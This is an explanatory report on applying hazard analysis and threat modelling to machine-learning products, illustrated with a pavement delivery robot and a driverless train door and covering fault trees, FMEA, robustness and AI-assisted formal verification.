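# Hazard Analysis and Threat Modelling in Machine-Learning Operations

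## Machine-learning operations and the vocabulary of hazards and threats

Hazard analysis is a safety engineering practice in which engineers work out how a system could cause harm before anything has gone wrong. Threat modelling comes from software security, where engineers ask how someone could deliberately make a system cause harm. Both practices developed around aircraft, chemical plants and ordinary software, whose designers can usually write down what each part should do. A machine-learned model instead gets its rule for turning inputs into outputs from a training program, which fits the rule to example data. For many inputs, the developers could not say beforehand what the right output would be. Companies nevertheless build such models into products that drive vehicles or moderate photographs, and they replace the models often, using practices and tools called machine-learning operations,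 or MLOps.

*Continuous Delivery for Machine Learning*, an article on release practice, cites a 2015 paper by Sculley and colleagues at Google, who found that machine-learning code makes up only a small fraction of a real machine-learning system. The rest is infrastructure and processes. Harm can start anywhere in these, so an analysis that covers only the model will miss much of it.

### The life of a model

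Suppose a company uses small robots to deliver groceries along city pavements. Each robot carries a camera, a model that finds pedestrians in its images, and a speed controller that slows the robot when the model detects someone ahead. The model goes through the stages that *Automating the ML Pipeline* describes. This is a chapter of a Carnegie Mellon University textbook on building products around machine-learned models. This report also cites several of the book's other chapters below.

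The company first collects data by driving robots around manually and storing the video, and it may buy weather or map data from outside suppliers. People then label the pictures by drawing a box around every pedestrian. Labellers make mistakes, so teams often give the same picture to several of them and accept a label only when they agree. Frequent disagreement can mean that the task is hard or that the instructions are unclear, for example about whether a person on a scooter counts as a pedestrian. Labelling by hand is also slow. Letting an existing model propose the boxes is cheaper, but labellers may then approve them without checking.

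Next, code cleans the data and converts it into the numerical form the training program needs. Bugs at this stage are hard to notice because they usually just make the model less accurate, rather than crashing the program as bugs in ordinary code often do.

After training, the team evaluates the model by running it on labelled pictures kept out of training and counting the errors. It may also keep separate test sets for particular groups or conditions, such as children or wet streets at dusk, because a good average can hide a bad result on any of them. The detector matters only through its effect on what the robot does, so someone also has to test it together with the speed controller. A model that passes goes into a model registry, which stores every version along with its evaluation results and other records of how it was made. If a robot later misbehaves, the team can use the registry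 to find out which version it was running.

The robot's other software reaches the model through an inference service, a small program that loads the model, accepts a request (here, a camera picture) and returns a prediction. In web products the service normally runs on a server. *Deploying a Model* points out that sending constant video to a server is usually impractical for a drone avoiding obstacles. The same applies to a robot among pedestrians, so each robot would carry its own copy of the service. The chapter also warns of training–serving skew, a mismatch between how code prepares inputs during training and in use. Suppose the training code lists each pixel's colours in the order red, green, blue, and the robot's code reverses that order. The model then receives pictures with red and blue swapped, but it still returns predictions and no error message appears.

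A careful company first releases the new version to a few robots, in what engineers call a canary release. It monitors them before it updates the rest or rolls back to the previous version. To do this it uses telemetry, the measurements that a running product sends back to its operators. For the robots, these might include every detection, the time each prediction took, every hard stop, and every time a remote operator took over.

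Telemetry matters more here than in most software because of drift, which is change over time in the data a model receives or in the right answers for those data. For example, people start wearing long coats in winter, or the company expands to a city with more electric scooters. The error rate then rises even though the model has not changed. Raschka (2024), in *Machine Learning Q and AI*, counts such shifts among the most common problems of models in production. *ML Operations*, a textbook chapter, explains that the performance of machine-learning systems declines without setting off any alarm, unlike ordinary software, which fails with error messages.

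The usual remedy is retraining on newer data. An engineer can start it by hand, a scheduler can run it every month, or the monitoring system can trigger it when results get worse. Much of the new data is telemetry from the robots, so outsiders who can influence what the robots record have some influence over the next model. The pipeline is the automated sequence from data collection through training and evaluation to deployment, and it needs as much scrutiny as the robot.

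### What MLOps adds, and what "responsible" covers

MLOps descends from DevOps, which joins the development of software with its operation, the work of deploying, running and updating it. *SecMLOps* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) traces DevOps to Patrick Debois at the Agile Conference in 2008, and to an older conflict between developers, who pushed for frequent updates, and operators, who wanted stability. *Towards Secure MLOps* (Patel, Tripathi and colleagues, 2025) dates MLOps to 2015 and quotes a description of it as "an assembly line for building and running machine learning models". Neither term has a single agreed definition, according to *Planning for Operations*, another chapter of the Carnegie Mellon textbook.

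Unlike an ordinary program, a machine-learning product changes when its training data change as well as when somebody edits its code, and its performance can change when the world does. An MLOps team therefore keeps versions of data and models as well as code, checks incoming data for gaps and oddities, looks for drift, and retrains models repeatedly. *Planning for Operations* cites an interview study that summarised practitioners' aims as velocity (trying ideas quickly), validation (testing and monitoring automatically) and versioning (keeping old versions to fall back on). The chapter also cautions that techniques suited to a huge web service are likely a poor fit for autonomous trains or for models inside mobile apps. This caution is relevant to delivery robots, which fall somewhere between the web service and the train.

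Safety engineers have traditionally worked in slower cycles. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by a US expert committee, describes the V-model, in which a team analyses requirements, then designs, then verifies and tests. The model emphasises catching errors early because late ones cost far more to fix. The committee presents DevOps as a newer, more iterative alternative. It also states that a traditional safety argument depends on the system operating in surroundings similar to those its designers considered. Drift makes the surroundings less similar, and every retraining replaces a part that the original analysis covered. A hazard analysis done only once, at the start, will therefore go out of date much sooner for a machine-learning system than for a pressure valve.

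"Responsible machine-learning engineering" is a looser term. *Responsible Engineering* reports that the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch had catalogued 173 sets of ethics guidelines, all with similar principles of transparency, equality, accountability and safety, and some with further demands such as benefit to society. The chapter itself lists fairness, safety, security and privacy, and transparency and accountability as concerns. It adds two technical supports: the ability to reproduce a model and trace where it came from, and the ability to explain its predictions. Such lists name the qualities a product should have, but not the situations in which the robot company's product will lack them. Hazard analysis and threat modelling might fill that gap. The textbook's chapter *Safety* argues that hazard analysis, and the design changes that follow from it, should be the key focus of development for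 anyone who wants a safe system.

### Loss, hazard, failure, threat and risk

Safety and security engineers distinguish between these words, though people use them almost interchangeably in conversation. The distinctions determine what a team looks for. The hazard in the table below comes from *Safety*, and the other examples extend it.

| Term | Meaning | On the delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | An outcome that a stakeholder wants to prevent | A pedestrian breaks a wrist; a stranger obtains the street video |
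| Hazard | A state of the whole system that can lead to a loss under some conditions of its surroundings | The robot is going too fast while not recognising pedestrians |
| Failure | A component, or the whole system, does not do its job | The brakes do not respond |
| Failure mode | One particular way in which a component can do its job wrongly | The detector reports a person one second too late |
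| Threat | A way in which an attacker could violate a security requirement | Someone replaces the detector with a doctored model |
| Vulnerability | A gap in the defences that lets a threat succeed | The robots install any model file without checking who issued it |
| Risk | The severity of a possible harm combined with its likelihood | Serious injury, very unlikely on any one trip |

A hazard is necessary for the accident and does not always produce it. Write *H* for the hazardous state in the table, and *C* for the circumstances that turn it into a collision: somebody is in the robot's path, too close for it to stop, and does not step aside. For collisions that come about in this way,

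P(collision) = P(*H*) × P(*C* | *H*),

where the last term is the probability of those circumstances given that the robot is already in the hazardous state. To take invented figures, suppose *H* occurs on one trip in 1,000, and *C* accompanies it on one in 50 of those trips. The company should then expect a collision about once in 50,000 trips. On the other 49 of every 50 hazardous trips the groceries arrive and nobody files a report. A clean accident record over a few thousand trips is thus quite compatible with a robot that regularly enters a dangerous state, and a team that waits for accidents will learn about the state late.

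Engineers concentrate on *H* because they have little control over who walks on the pavement, but a good deal over whether the robot moves fast while failing to detect people. "Necessary" needs some qualification, because a robot that has recognised a pedestrian can still hit that person if its brakes fail. Brake failure is a separate hazard that leads to the same loss, so it needs its own entry in the analysis.

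An average such as one in 1,000 can be misleading when a model is involved. *Planning for Mistakes* gives the example of an obstacle detector for trains that is right 99.99 percent of the time on average but consistently fails to detect wheelchair users. Steel axles break more or less independently, so averages describe their failures well, but a model generally makes the same mistake every time it gets the same input. For a wheelchair user on the robot's route, the chance of *H* could be close to one.

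Failures and hazards can each occur without the other. If the detector misses a passer-by while the robot is parked outside a shop, the detector has failed, but this hazard is absent. Now suppose the detector reliably finds people up to four metres away, as its developers promised, and the speed controller keeps to its permitted top speed, but the robot needs five metres to stop at that speed. The robot is dangerous even though both parts work as specified. *Safety* lists such unanticipated interactions among the common sources of accidents, along with wrong assumptions and the use of a system in situations it was not built for.

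The word "failure" is also harder to apply to machine learning. A brake fails when it departs from its specification. A pedestrian detector has no specification that gives the correct output for every possible picture, and it may overlook a child even though its code runs without error. Engineers therefore have to judge it by its purpose. By that standard, overlooking a child is a failure, but it is less clear what the detector should return for a half-hidden figure on a poster.

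An incident in Pittsburgh shows why the list of losses should come before the list of failures. *Responsible Engineering* reproduces a post by a wheelchair user who was trapped in the road on Forbes Avenue because a delivery robot was standing in the dropped kerb they needed to get off the crossing. An engineer who thinks only of collisions will treat a stationary robot as safe, but here it was the hazard. Whether the episode counts as harm depends on the definition. The National Academies committee says that harm typically means injury, or damage to health, property or the environment. *Safety* also includes stress and financial loss. "Loss", as the table defines it, is broader than either, because the stakeholders decide what belongs on the list.

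Security analysis starts from requirements. *Security and Privacy* sorts them into the usual categories of confidentiality (only authorised people can read the data), integrity (only authorised people can change the data) and availability (the system keeps working). A threat to the robots' video concerns confidentiality and may never injure anyone. The doctored model in the table, however, violates integrity and puts the robot into the same hazardous state that a dirty lens or a bad training run might cause, so both threat modelling and hazard analysis need to cover that state.

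Vulnerabilities can be plain bugs, but the chapter says they often come from design, such as relying on an unreliable model for a critical security task. It also notes that developers must defend against every possible attack, while an attacker needs to find only one weakness. Accidents differ from attacks in that no opponent is looking for the place where a failure would do the most damage.

Risk combines the severity and likelihood of harm, so a rare, grave harm can be compared with a frequent, mild one. The National Academies committee calls a system safe when its risk is below the tolerable risk, the level that society accepts in a given context. Safety in this sense is never absolute, and the same aircraft has a different tolerable risk in commercial service than in military use. The committee cites a fatality risk of 0.11 per million flights for commercial jets in 2022. Nobody has settled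 on a tolerable risk for pavement robots. *Safety* suggests that people might accept them if accidents were rare and much less frequent than those human operators cause. This proposal is reasonable, but it leaves open who gets to accept the risk on behalf of pedestrians.

### Forward and backward analysis

A team can search for problems in two directions. A forward analysis starts from something that could go wrong in one component and traces the consequences. For example, if the detector overlooks a person in a wheelchair, the team asks what the speed controller does next and whether the robot is then in a hazardous state. The team asks the same questions about assumptions that might not hold, such as the assumption that the camera lens is clean. FMEA (failure modes and effects analysis) and HAZOP (hazard and operability study) work in this direction.

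In a backward analysis, the team starts from the hazard and looks for everything that could cause it. For a robot that is going too fast while not recognising pedestrians, *Safety* lists four possible causes: a misjudgement of the right speed for the conditions, a wrong prediction by the pedestrian detector, a bug in the speed controller, and a brake malfunction. Only the second is a model error, though the first may also involve a model. Fault tree analysis is the best-known backward method.

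Each direction can miss hazards. Someone who works forward through the components can easily overlook the mismatch between a detector's four-metre range and a five-metre stopping distance, because neither component is faulty. Someone who works backward can explain only the hazards already on the list, which might not include the blocked kerb. Teams therefore alternate. They might discover a hazard by working forward from a wrong prediction, then work backward from it to find causes unrelated to the model. Accident reports from similar products are good starting points for the backward search, and published catalogues of model errors for the forward one. None of this guarantees a complete list, and *Safety* says the same of every hazard analysis technique.

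### Where the methods come from

The safety methods come from military, aerospace and chemical engineering. By the dates usually given, the United States military issued its first FMEA procedure in 1949, engineers at Bell Telephone Laboratories devised fault trees in the early 1960s to study the Minuteman missile's launch controls, and Imperial Chemical Industries developed HAZOP for its British plants in the same decade. Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology later built STPA (system-theoretic process analysis) on an accident model that she published in 2004. There is no conventional date for when these methods entered machine learning. Most of the safety standards that offer ready-made lists of hazards for cars, aircraft and medical devices predate the broad adoption of machine learning, according to *Safety*. By autumn 2025, the Carnegie Mellon course *Machine Learning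 in Production* (Kaestner and Vasilescu, 2025) was teaching STPA and fault trees as ordinary tools for anticipating a model's mistakes.

STRIDE is a checklist of six kinds of threat that Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg wrote for Microsoft's product teams in 1999. Its first use on a learned model is hard to date. Attacks on such models go back at least to the early days of spam filtering, when spammers misspelled telltale words to get past learned filters. A recent application of STRIDE, though certainly not the first, is the analysis of a pedestrian-detection system that Zhang and colleagues published in January 2026.

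## Whether a more accurate model makes a safer system

In *Safety*, Christian Kästner, who wrote the Carnegie Mellon textbook, argues that better models help but that no model is safe or unsafe by itself. He thinks engineers should begin their analysis with the whole system and the harm it could do, and should treat every learned model as an unreliable component whose next prediction may always be wrong. A company whose delivery robots kept hitting pedestrians would probably start by improving the pedestrian detector, which he considers the wrong place to start.

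### Safety and reliability

A component is reliable if it does what its specification requires, and engineers often measure reliability by the mean time between failures. Safety is about accidents and how much harm they do. Kästner illustrates the difference with an example from Nancy Leveson, the engineer behind STPA. A tank holds flammable gas under pressure. Thicker walls make the tank more reliable because it bursts less often. But when it does burst, the pressure inside may be much higher and the explosion more violent. A valve that releases gas when the pressure gets too high may improve safety more, even if the walls stay thin.

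A better detector may not make a system safer if the company uses it to run its robots faster. Suppose a new model halves the number of collisions, and the company then raises the robots' top speed from 6 to 10 kilometres an hour. A robot's kinetic energy grows with the square of its speed, so a collision at top speed now involves about 2.8 times as much energy. With half as many collisions, the total energy of the impacts is 0.5 × 2.8 = 1.4 times what it was, a rise of 40 percent. These figures are invented, and injuries do not rise exactly in step with energy, but a company that has paid for a better detector has an obvious commercial reason to raise the speed.

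### The four premises

Kästner's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A learned model has no full functional specification.
2. It will sometimes be wrong.
3. Its errors are not random.
4. Engineers can build safe systems from unreliable parts, and accidents also happen when every part works as specified.

Therefore the analysis should start from the system and not from the model.

Training data specifies a pedestrian detector's correct output only for the labelled pictures it contains, although the National Academies committee writes that machine-learning components "are specified by their training data". Engineers can write some requirements for all other pictures, for example that every box the detector draws must lie inside the picture, but these are far from enough to determine where the pedestrians are.

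*Planning for Mistakes* gives several reasons to expect that models will sometimes be wrong. Models learn correlations whether or not they reflect a cause. Image models have mistaken dogs in snow for wolves and failed to recognise cows on beaches because they had learned to rely on the background. A train's detector may recognise adults reliably but miss children or unicyclists if the training data contained none. Developers can fix such problems one at a time, but Kästner thinks they are unlikely ever to make errors so rare that nobody has to worry about them, especially where an error could seriously injure someone. This is a forecast about technology, so technical progress could weaken it more than any other part of the argument.

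The train detector that is 99.99 percent accurate on average but misses wheelchair users shows that a model's errors may not be random. If one in every 10,000 people who come in front of the train uses a wheelchair, the detector can miss all of them and be right about everybody else. Suppose it examines ten pictures of the same person before the train has to brake. If each picture carried an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of missing the person in all ten would be (1/10,000)¹⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, which is effectively zero. For a wheelchair user, the chance is close to one because the detector repeats the same error in nearly every picture. Installing a second copy of the model would not help, and Kästner adds that different models trained on the same data tend to make similar mistakes, so engineers can't multiply their error rates as they would for independent backup components.

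The last premise contains two claims, and driverless trains illustrate the first. They usually run on fenced track, and their stations may have platform doors that open only when a train is there, so missing an obstacle need not cause a collision. If a system could not be made safe despite an unreliable model, the model's unreliability would be a reason not to build the product.

In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe (2022) takes from Leveson the lesson that high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety". He discusses a crash near Williston, Florida, in May 2016, in which a Tesla using the company's Autopilot feature hit a lorry crossing the highway, and the Tesla's driver died. Tesla first said that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the lorry's white side against a bright sky. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the system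 had not been designed to identify a lorry crossing the car's path, and that its design let drivers stop paying attention for long periods. On this account, the automation arguably did what it was designed to do. Better vision might have prevented the crash, but so might restricting Autopilot to situations where a vision error could not be dangerous, which Dobbe also suggests.

Dobbe's other example is a model that predicts crime. Developers can adjust the model until it passes a statistical test of fairness. If the police who use it still make more arrests in neighbourhoods they already patrol heavily, the outcome is still discriminatory, and the arrests become training data for the next model. An engineer who examined only the model's outputs would not find this discrimination.

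The premises are persuasive for products in which a mistake can do serious harm. They matter less for Kästner's low-risk example, a model that suggests replies to emails, because the user can ignore a bad suggestion. But to learn that a model's mistakes do little harm, a team looks at what surrounds the model, which is a small piece of system analysis.

### What robustness guarantees

Researchers who do think about safety often turn to robustness, partly because it has a precise definition. A model *f* is robust at an input *x* if

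for all *x′* with *d*(*x*, *x′*) < *ε*, *f*(*x′*) = *f*(*x*),

where *d* measures the distance between two inputs and *ε* is the largest change that the model should tolerate. For the delivery robot, *x* might be a picture of a person on the pavement and *x′* the same picture with slight blur. The condition requires the detector to give the same answer for both.

The robustness condition does not require the answer to be right. A detector that reported an empty pavement for every picture would satisfy it for any *ε*, and the robot would never slow down. Even when the answer is stable and correct, the robot may still be unable to stop in time. Kästner classes robustness under reliability because it describes how consistently one component behaves, whatever the rest of the system does with the result.

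A useful model also cannot satisfy the robustness condition everywhere. A long series of steps, each smaller than *ε*, can turn a picture with a pedestrian into one without. If the model must keep the same answer at every step, it must give the same answer for both pictures. Engineers therefore check robustness input by input, or report an average over many inputs, which is hard to translate into a claim about safety.

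They also have to choose *d*, which determines what the model should be robust against. Rain on the lens, a tilted camera and poor light each require a different *d*. According to the National Academies committee, simple alterations to an image often cannot represent real changes such as the weather. Computing power is another obstacle. *Safety* reports that a rigorous check of one prediction often takes as much computing as several thousand ordinary predictions. For a robot that processes ten images a second, checking every prediction would take as much computing as tens of thousands of ordinary predictions a second.

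The check can contribute to safety if a team has the resources to run it. If slight blur changes the detector's output, the robot could slow down or call a remote operator. The benefit then comes from deciding what the robot should do when the detector's output is uncertain.

### The objection from rapid progress

Kästner's forecast that errors will remain common enough to matter now looks less secure. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on 544 text and image questions that people find easy. The researchers wrote the questions between May and July 2026 and kept only those that at least one leading model of the time had got wrong at least once in four tries. By November, the five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. One person, working without tools, got about 91 percent right on the original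 questions, without the researchers' variations. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 86 percent on a single try, and the next version, 5.2, scored 93 percent. An engineering manager could reasonably conclude that waiting for the next model will remove more hazards than a week of workshops, and at lower cost.

Kelly and colleagues also measured consistency, with less reassuring results. They grouped the questions into sets of four close variants and estimated the chance that a model would answer each variant correctly four times in a row, for a total of 16 correct answers. The five best models averaged 86 percent, and the top model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4 percent.

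GPT-6.2 Astra's errors cluster on a few questions. The model was right 97.8 percent of the time on a single try. If its errors fell independently and evenly on all questions, its chance of answering a question correctly 16 times out of 16 would be 0.978¹⁶, or about 70 percent. The actual figure is much higher because the model gets nearly every question right every time and a few wrong every time. Giving it four tries at each question, and counting any success, raises its score only from 97.8 to 97.9 percent. Retrying is therefore almost useless as a safeguard for this model, as we would expect from Kästner's premise that errors are not random.

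The rule that a model repeats its mistake on the same input fits these language models less well than it fits a typical pedestrian detector. Averaged over all 18 models, only about half of the shortfall in consistency came from questions that a model got wrong on all six recorded tries, and the rest came from questions that it sometimes got right.

The systematic errors are also hard to anticipate. In one family of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, with 78 wrong answers in 108 tries. The other three variants together had only 11 wrong answers. A team could not have found this weakness by asking what people find difficult, because questions that all four human raters had solved were no easier for the models than questions that one rater had missed.

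For products that depend on cameras, the type of error matters. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and letting models reason for longer, a common way to get better answers, did little to reduce these errors. When the researchers cut the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its consistency fell by 42 percentage points on mathematical and algorithmic questions but by only 3 on visual ones. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a separate test of visual perception, found similarly uneven results. Accuracy at counting objects stayed between 4.6 and 27.5 percent even as overall accuracy rose. Before a later update added another model, all eight models had failed 16 percent of the items in all three runs.

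Kelly and colleagues deliberately chose questions that a model had got wrong, and they tested general-purpose models rather than specialised detectors, so none of these percentages is an error rate for a delivery robot. Their findings weaken the premise that models will sometimes be wrong, but only in the sense that errors are becoming rarer. They mostly support the premise that errors are not random. They do not affect the premise about systems, because even a perfect detector would not have moved the robot that blocked the dropped kerb in Pittsburgh.

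Kelly and colleagues measured errors but not costs, so the claim about cost remains open. If nearly all of a product's hazards come from misperception, a more accurate model may well be the cheapest remedy, but the manager would need at least a rough hazard analysis to know whether they do.

### The objection from formal verification

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification, usually with a computer checking every step. Kästner acknowledges that it can provide this guarantee for ordinary software, "at substantial cost". It used to be too expensive for most projects. The proof for seL4, the small core of an operating system, took about twenty person-years. If AI can now write such proofs cheaply, perhaps engineers can eliminate faults instead of planning for them.

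Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Anthropic, working with a company called Theorem, had its model Claude prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. Each library already had at least one fuzz harness, a small test program that feeds it random data to see whether it crashes. Software turned each harness into a theorem stating that the program does not crash on any input smaller than 64 megabytes. Claude then wrote a proof, which a separate program checked. When Claude found a real bug, it repaired the library and proved the theorem for the repaired version. The project covered 239 harnesses and found hundreds of bugs.

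This greatly improves the prospects for the conventional code in a machine-learning product, such as the library that decodes the robot's camera images. The premise that learned models lack a full specification still holds, because "finds every pedestrian", unlike "never crashes", doesn't have a definite meaning for every input. A proof that the code around the model never crashes would also miss some faults, such as swapping red and blue in a picture before passing it to the detector.

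Proofs about neural networks themselves were much less advanced when the National Academies committee reported in 2025. Researchers were testing their methods on collections of small images, and the committee judged these methods orders of magnitude behind the perception models then in use. It thought they could not feasibly be scaled up to give meaningful safety guarantees for large general-purpose models. That judgement came before AI wrote proofs on Anthropic's scale, and the part about computing effort may soon be out of date. Even if proofs took less computing, someone would still have to decide what the network should do.

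Lim and colleagues raise a different difficulty, about the premise that accidents can happen when every part works as specified. They describe an illustrative library that hands out stored data in chunks. Its harness reads once and stops, and a proof that the harness never crashes is valid. But if another program reads 40 bytes twice from a store of 64, only 24 bytes remain for the second read. The library still hands over 40, reading 16 bytes past the end of the store, even though the program used it as its designers intended. Lim and colleagues propose harnesses that cover every legitimate sequence of calls and have released them for 29 libraries, though they expect these to be harder to prove.

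Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue more generally in *The proof is in the spec* that a proof checker can confirm that a theorem follows from a formal description of a program, but not that the description matches the program or that the theorem is the one people needed. They write for Runtime Verification, a company that does verification work and so has some interest in the matter. They cite a benchmark in which formal descriptions written by leading models scored nearly 100 percent for syntax but about 46 percent for agreement with the real code. Mismatched descriptions are less of a concern for Anthropic's proofs, which are about the compiled program itself, but the theorem proved could still be the wrong one.

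Lim and colleagues conclude that deciding what to prove has replaced proving it as the bottleneck. Hazard analysis can identify some of the properties to prove. A team that has listed "too fast while not recognising pedestrians" as a hazard could try to prove that the speed controller never exceeds walking pace unless the detector has reported a clear path within the last fifth of a second. The controller is ordinary code, so the proof should be feasible. It would guarantee that the robot slows down when the detector stops responding, but not when the detector misses a wheelchair user and reports a clear path.

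## Fault tree analysis, FMEA and HAZOP for learned components

Engineers can use fault tree analysis, FMEA and HAZOP to work out what else has to go wrong before a detector's mistake hurts somebody. In *Planning for Mistakes*, Kästner demonstrates them on the automatic door of a driverless train, which is simple enough to analyse in full.

A camera above the door sends pictures to a vision model, which reports whether anyone is in the doorway. When the model reports that the doorway is empty, a controller closes the door. If the door presses against something, a pressure sensor in its edge makes it reopen. A human operator can override both, for example when a broken sensor would otherwise keep the train in the station. The main safety requirement is that the door must not trap people.

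### Fault tree analysis

A fault tree is a diagram of the ways a system failure can happen. The root is the top event, in which the whole system violates a requirement in the real world. Here the top event is "the door traps a passenger". "The model misses a passenger" is not a top event, because the pressure sensor may still reopen the door.

The team breaks the top event down into the events that could cause it and joins them with gates. An AND gate means all the events must happen, while an OR gate means any one of them is enough. The team stops when it judges that more detail wouldn't be useful, and the events it leaves undivided are the basic events.

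```
The door traps a passenger
└─ OR
   ├─ AND
   │  ├─ The vision system does not report the passenger
   │  │  └─ OR: model error, camera defect, poor lighting
   │  └─ The pressure sensor does not reopen the door
   │     └─ OR: sensor malfunction, crash of the sensor software
   └─ An operator wrongly overrides both
```

To find these events, engineers look for components that might not meet their specifications and for assumptions about the surroundings that might not hold. Poor lighting violates the assumption that the platform would be bright enough for the camera, even though no component has broken.

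A cut set is a set of basic events that is enough to cause the top event. It is minimal if removing any one of its events would prevent the top event. A camera defect and a sensor malfunction form a minimal cut set, but adding poor lighting makes the set no longer minimal. This tree has seven minimal cut sets. Six pair one of the three vision events with one of the two sensor events. The seventh contains only the wrong override, which is a single point of failure because it can cause the top event alone.

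A team can use the cut sets to redesign the system in two ways. It can add an event to a set, for instance by installing a second pressure sensor, so that more things have to go wrong at once. It can also remove an event entirely. In the tree above, the door can close on someone after the sensor software has crashed. Kästner would remove the crash from the tree by keeping the door open whenever that software stops responding.

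He recommends leaving a model's error as a basic event. An engineer can trace a sensor malfunction to a corroded contact and replace the contact, but can rarely do more than guess whether a model missed a passenger because of an unusual coat or a gap in the training data. The door needs protection against a missed passenger whatever the cause.

Some researchers divide the error further. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) uses different types of misclassification as basic events, which is practical because a team can count them. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) sorts the causes of a faulty prediction into hardware failure, an unstable model and improper input. Separating out improper input is worthwhile if the team can act on it, for example by rejecting black or blurred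 pictures before they reach the model.

### What happens when failures coincide

With probabilities for the basic events, a team can calculate the probability of the top event. The following figures are invented, and they apply to occasions when a passenger is in the doorway as the door is about to close. The model misses the passenger 1 time in 1,000, the pressure sensor fails 1 time in 10,000, and an operator wrongly overrides both 1 time in 1,000,000. If the failures are independent,

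P(trapped) ≈ (1/1,000 × 1/10,000) + 1/1,000,000 = 1.1 in a million.

The override accounts for about 91 percent of the total. Halving the model's miss rate would reduce the total by less than 5 percent, so the company should spend its money on the override procedure.

Now suppose that 1 percent of the model's misses coincide with a sensor miss. Then

P(trapped) ≈ (1/1,000 × 1/100) + 1/1,000,000 = 11 in a million,

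which is ten times higher. Joint failures of the model and the sensor now account for 91 percent of the total, and halving the model's miss rate would reduce it by about 45 percent. The company's best investment has changed even though each component fails exactly as often as before. The sensor still fails 1 time in 10,000, but a tenth of its failures now happen when the model has failed too. Testing each component separately would not reveal this. The team has to test them together, on the same difficult cases.

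The camera and the pressure sensor could plausibly fail together. A small child's fingers are hard to see and press only lightly on the door. Frost can cover the lens and also stiffen the rubber around the sensor. Engineers call it common-cause failure when one cause disables several components they had expected to fail independently. A second pressure sensor would help very little with the child's fingers, because it would probably miss them too. A light beam across the doorway might be better, since it doesn't depend on pressure or on recognising a person.

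VDA's *Technical risk analysis of software-based functionalities* (2025), a guide from the German car industry's association, describes a separate method for finding common causes of failure. The team goes through scenarios such as a power failure or false data from a shared sensor. It also looks at what the components share in their software and development, including libraries and compilers. For learned components, the team should also check for shared training data.

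If the model always misses a certain kind of passenger, as the train detector described earlier missed wheelchair users, only the sensor protects them, and their risk is 1/10,000 + 1/1,000,000, or 101 in a million. That is about 92 times the figure the company would calculate if it assumed that the model and sensor fail independently.

People disagree about how far to trust such numbers. VDA considers the quantitative part of fault tree analysis usually inapplicable to software, for which reliable failure statistics rarely exist. It suits learned models somewhat better, because a team can count their errors on test pictures. *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning* (2020) recommends using an upper bound on the error rate instead of the measured rate. For example, if a model finds everyone in 3,000 independent test pictures, its measured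 miss rate is zero, but the team can claim with 95 percent confidence only that the true rate is below about 1 in 1,000. This bound holds only while the pictures from the trains resemble the test pictures, and it does not show how often the model and the sensor fail together.

*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* proposes running the calculation in reverse to find out how good the model has to be. If the railway accepts a risk of 2 in a million and the override accounts for half of it, 1 in a million is left for joint failures of the model and sensor. If the two fail independently, an assumption few teams will have tested, the model may miss 1 passenger in 100. If instead 1 percent of the model's misses coincide with a sensor miss, it may miss only 1 in 10,000, which is a requirement 100 times stricter.

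Even without numbers, a fault tree shows where one mistake is enough to cause harm. But it covers only a top event the team already knows about, and it can omit causes. The tree above, for example, has no branch for a door that a passenger forces shut by hand.

### Failure modes and effects analysis

In FMEA, the team lists the failure modes of each component and traces their effects on the whole system. A learned component always has at least one failure mode, a wrong prediction, but that entry is usually too coarse. A passenger the model fails to detect may be injured, whereas a false alarm delays the train, and the two errors need different remedies. Kästner suggests consulting published lists of common mistakes in object and pedestrian detection.

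The first four rows below are about the door model and the last three about the pipeline that produces and watches it.

| Component | Failure mode | Effect | Possible cause | How to notice it | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision model | Misses a person in the doorway | The door closes on them unless the sensor reacts | Few training pictures of similar people | The sensor reopens the door just after the model reported it empty | Keep the sensor independent of the model; add the picture to the test set |
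| Vision model | Reports a person in an empty doorway | The train leaves late | A reflection in the glass | The door stays open unusually long | Let a remote operator look and override |
| Vision model | Answers two seconds late | The controller acts on an old picture | An overloaded computer | Time stamps on the answers | Keep the door open until a fresh answer arrives |
| Vision model | Finds a passenger but not the pushchair behind them | The door closes on the pushchair | Labellers marked only people | The sensor reopens the door | Label pushchairs, sticks and bags too |
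| Labels | Describe doorways with half-hidden people as empty | The next model learns to miss such people | Unclear instructions | Labellers disagree about the same picture | Clarify the instructions and relabel |
| Training job | Skips a folder of night pictures without an error message | The new model does worse after dark | Somebody renamed the folder | The run uses fewer pictures than the last one | Stop the pipeline when the count drops |
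| Monitor | Receives no data from some trains | Nobody notices a rising miss rate | An update changed the message format | A daily count of trains that report | Treat missing data as an alarm |

Teams usually also score each row for severity, likelihood and ease of detection, to decide what to fix first.

The model and the pipeline may not belong in one table. In *Failure Modes in ML*, posted to a mailing list for safety engineers, Pai (2019) asked whether it was common to mix them, after Microsoft published a list that did. He pointed out that failures in building a component can cause failures in the component itself. In the door's table, bad labels produce a model that misses half-hidden people, which is one way the failure in the first row can happen. A team that added up the risks of both rows would count some injuries twice. The pipeline rows are still useful because they prompt earlier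 checks. For example, a count of training pictures can reveal the skipped folder before any train carries the new model.

Teams also have to decide how much of the pipeline to cover. *Beyond the ML Model* (2023) applied FMEA to the development of image generators, defining three scopes along the pipeline and analysing each separately. It cautions that the results can be "drastically different depending on the chosen scope". If the door's engineers had analysed only the model, they would have missed the silent monitor.

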